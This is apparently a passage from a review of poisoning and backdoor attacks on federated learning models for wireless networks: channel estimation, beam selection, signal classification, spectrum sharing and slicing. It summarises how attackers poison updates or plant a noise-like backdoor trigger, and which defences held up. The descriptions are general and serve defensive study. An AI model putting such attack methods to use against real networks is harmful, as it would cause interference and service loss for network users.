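Plain averaging made it worthwhile to attack a single station, because the server weighted each station's update by its share of the data. Suppose 20% of 2,000 measurements are false and all go to one station, while the genuine ones are spread evenly over the ten. That station then holds 400 false and 160 genuine measurements, or 28% of the data, so its update gets 28% of the weight instead of 10%. In the simulation, once about 30% of the users were attackers who reversed their measurements, the global model fitted the false measurements as well as the genuine ones.

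Taking the median of the updates protected the model in a test with 20% attackers, because only one of the ten updates was wrong. But it slowed training when there was no attack. Fang and colleagues propose a variant called StoMedian, which keeps the median's protection and trained faster than plain averaging in the test without attackers.

All the tested aggregation rules failed when the same number of attackers spread out across all ten stations. Each station then had some false data, and all the updates were wrong in a similar way. The server could not detect the error by comparing updates because they all shared it.

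The stations can instead filter their own data before training. Each station runs the current global model on its measurements and replaces any that produce unusually large errors with copies of trusted measurements. This worked against all three kinds of false measurement. However, the global model must already be sound, and Fang and colleagues warn that the filter could discard genuine measurements of new conditions when the data are highly varied.

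The experiments used synthetic 5G data and measured only the error in the channel estimates. They did not allocate any resource blocks, so the loss of throughput is unknown.

At very high (millimetre-wave) frequencies, the network must also choose a narrow beam for each user. The wrong beam can be worse than a poor channel estimate. If it weakens the signal by 12 decibels, an SINR of 15 falls to about 1, and sending the same data takes roughly four times as many blocks.

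*6G mmWave Security Advancements through Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes using adaptive noise during training and differential privacy to protect federated models that predict the best beam. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a result may reveal about any one participant's data. Noise can hide small manipulations as well as private information, but too much would make the beam predictions less accurate.

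### Finding out who is using the spectrum

Some frequencies belong to a licensed user, but other devices may use them whenever that user is silent. A device that shares the spectrum this way has to recognise the signals it receives. It causes interference if it misses the licensed user's signal, and leaves the channel empty if it mistakes something else for that signal.

Suppose the licensed user transmits 45% of the time and a poisoned model is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the user is transmitting. The other devices then interfere with the licensed user 9% of the time, and the channel stays unused for another 11%.

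*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoning on models that recognise a signal's modulation, the way it carries data. Ten devices trained on a public set of radio signals with ten kinds of modulation. After 25 rounds, three of the devices began adding small distortions to their training signals, calculated to mislead the current model. With the strongest distortions and IID data, this lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points more than flipping labels did, and by 25 points more than adding random noise did.

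To defend against poisoning, the server keeps 500 signals of its own, covering eight of the ten kinds. It runs every device's model on them and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ a lot between devices, the server lowers the minimum accuracy for accepting a model, to tolerate honest devices with unusual or noisy data.

Under the strongest attack, this defence kept accuracy within 1 percentage point of its no-attack level on IID data, and within 4 points on non-IID data. The median and the trimmed mean did at least 9 and 13 points worse. By the researchers' count, the trimmed mean wrongly excluded about 38% of honest devices on non-IID data, compared with 0.3% for the new defence. Under the weakest attack on non-IID data, the median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than no defence, probably because losing honest updates reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

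A backdoor is harder to find with test signals. In *Attacking Modulation Recognition with Adversarial Federated Learning in Cognitive Radio-Enabled IoT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues use a trigger that resembles ordinary noise but follows a fixed mathematical rule. The malicious devices add it to some of their training signals and mislabel those signals. The trained model works normally until the attacker transmits the same noise over the air.

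When 25% of the devices were malicious, the attack lowered the global model's accuracy by about 20%. Attacks that distorted the signals without poisoning the training lowered it by less than 5%. The attacker needs to take part in the training and have a transmitter near the devices it wants to mislead. Ordinary jamming needs only the transmitter, so the backdoor's main advantage is that it works with a weak signal.

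*Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) treats the poisoning of models that identify licensed users as a game between a server and an attacker. The server decides which devices to admit, and the attacker decides whether to poison the training. The aim is to find an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. The analysis accounts for the harm of excluding honest devices, which a filter's detection rate does not measure.

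None of these experiments used the recognised signals to allocate spectrum. A 20% fall in accuracy might matter little if the model confuses two similar kinds of modulation, but a lot if it confuses the licensed user with other users.

### Allocating spectrum and power

*Federated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Spectrum Sharing in 6G Non-Terrestrial Networks* (Khaf and Kaddoum, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on spectrum use. In its simulation, users learn when to transmit on six channels shared with licensed users. Base stations and drones schedule the transmissions. Platforms at least 20 kilometres above the ground combine the models and exchange information by satellite.

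The defence works on both the measurements and the models. Users vote on whether a channel is occupied, and the majority decides. When the platforms average the models, they give less weight to those far from the rest. Khaf and Kaddoum report that, with 25% of the users compromised, the defence isolated the malicious updates and preserved the throughput of legitimate users.

A vote among a few users can still go wrong. If 25% of a large population is malicious and five users vote, malicious users will be the majority about 10% of the time. The weighting also has to allow for differences between honest users. In the simulation, licensed users occupy city channels 40% to 50% of the time but remote ones 15% to 25%. An honest user's model from a remote area could therefore look suspicious beside those from cities.

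The system used spectrum nearly eight times as efficiently as one without sharing, and it met the service requirements of 86% of the users who share the spectrum. These figures describe how well the sharing works. The important comparison for resistance to poisoning is between the same system with and without its defence, under the same attack.

*When Critics Disagree* (2026) examines an attack on a single reinforcement learning model, without federated learning. The model sets a transmitter's power and adjusts a reflecting panel that steers the signal towards the receiver. It has two critics, each of which estimates how good an action is. The attacker falsifies rewards mainly when their estimates differ widely, because the model is then uncertain and a false reward can change more of what it learns.

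A malicious device in federated learning could use the same timing on its own data, but the server would average its update with the honest ones. The results for a single model therefore do not show how much harm would reach the other devices.

### Slicing with one model or many

A network that divides its capacity into slices must accept or reject each service request. In an open radio access network, software from different suppliers can do this. *Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* (2023) simulates a reinforcement learning model that admits requests for two services and assigns them to two data centres. In the simulation, an attacker falsifies the states and rewards that the model receives.

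Without an attack, the model admitted more than 80% of requests at a moderate load. The attack reduced the model's performance by up to 93%, and the network served fewer requests while using more power.

As a defence, the operator trains four models with different settings and picks one at random in each time slot. The attacker poisons one of the four during training but does not know when the operator will use it. If three models each admit 80% of requests and the poisoned one admits 93% fewer (5.6%), the average admission rate is about 61%. The study reports a 70% improvement over the unprotected system but does not say whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the loss the defence recovered.

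*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) assesses attacks by the service agreements they break, a measure closer to what a slice's customers would notice than average reward is.

Random switching may not help much with federated learning. It works in the 2023 simulation because the attacker reaches only one model. If the same base stations helped to train all four models, a compromised station could poison them all. To prevent this, the operator would have to train each model with a different group of stations, but each group would have less data and fewer honest stations to outweigh an attacker.
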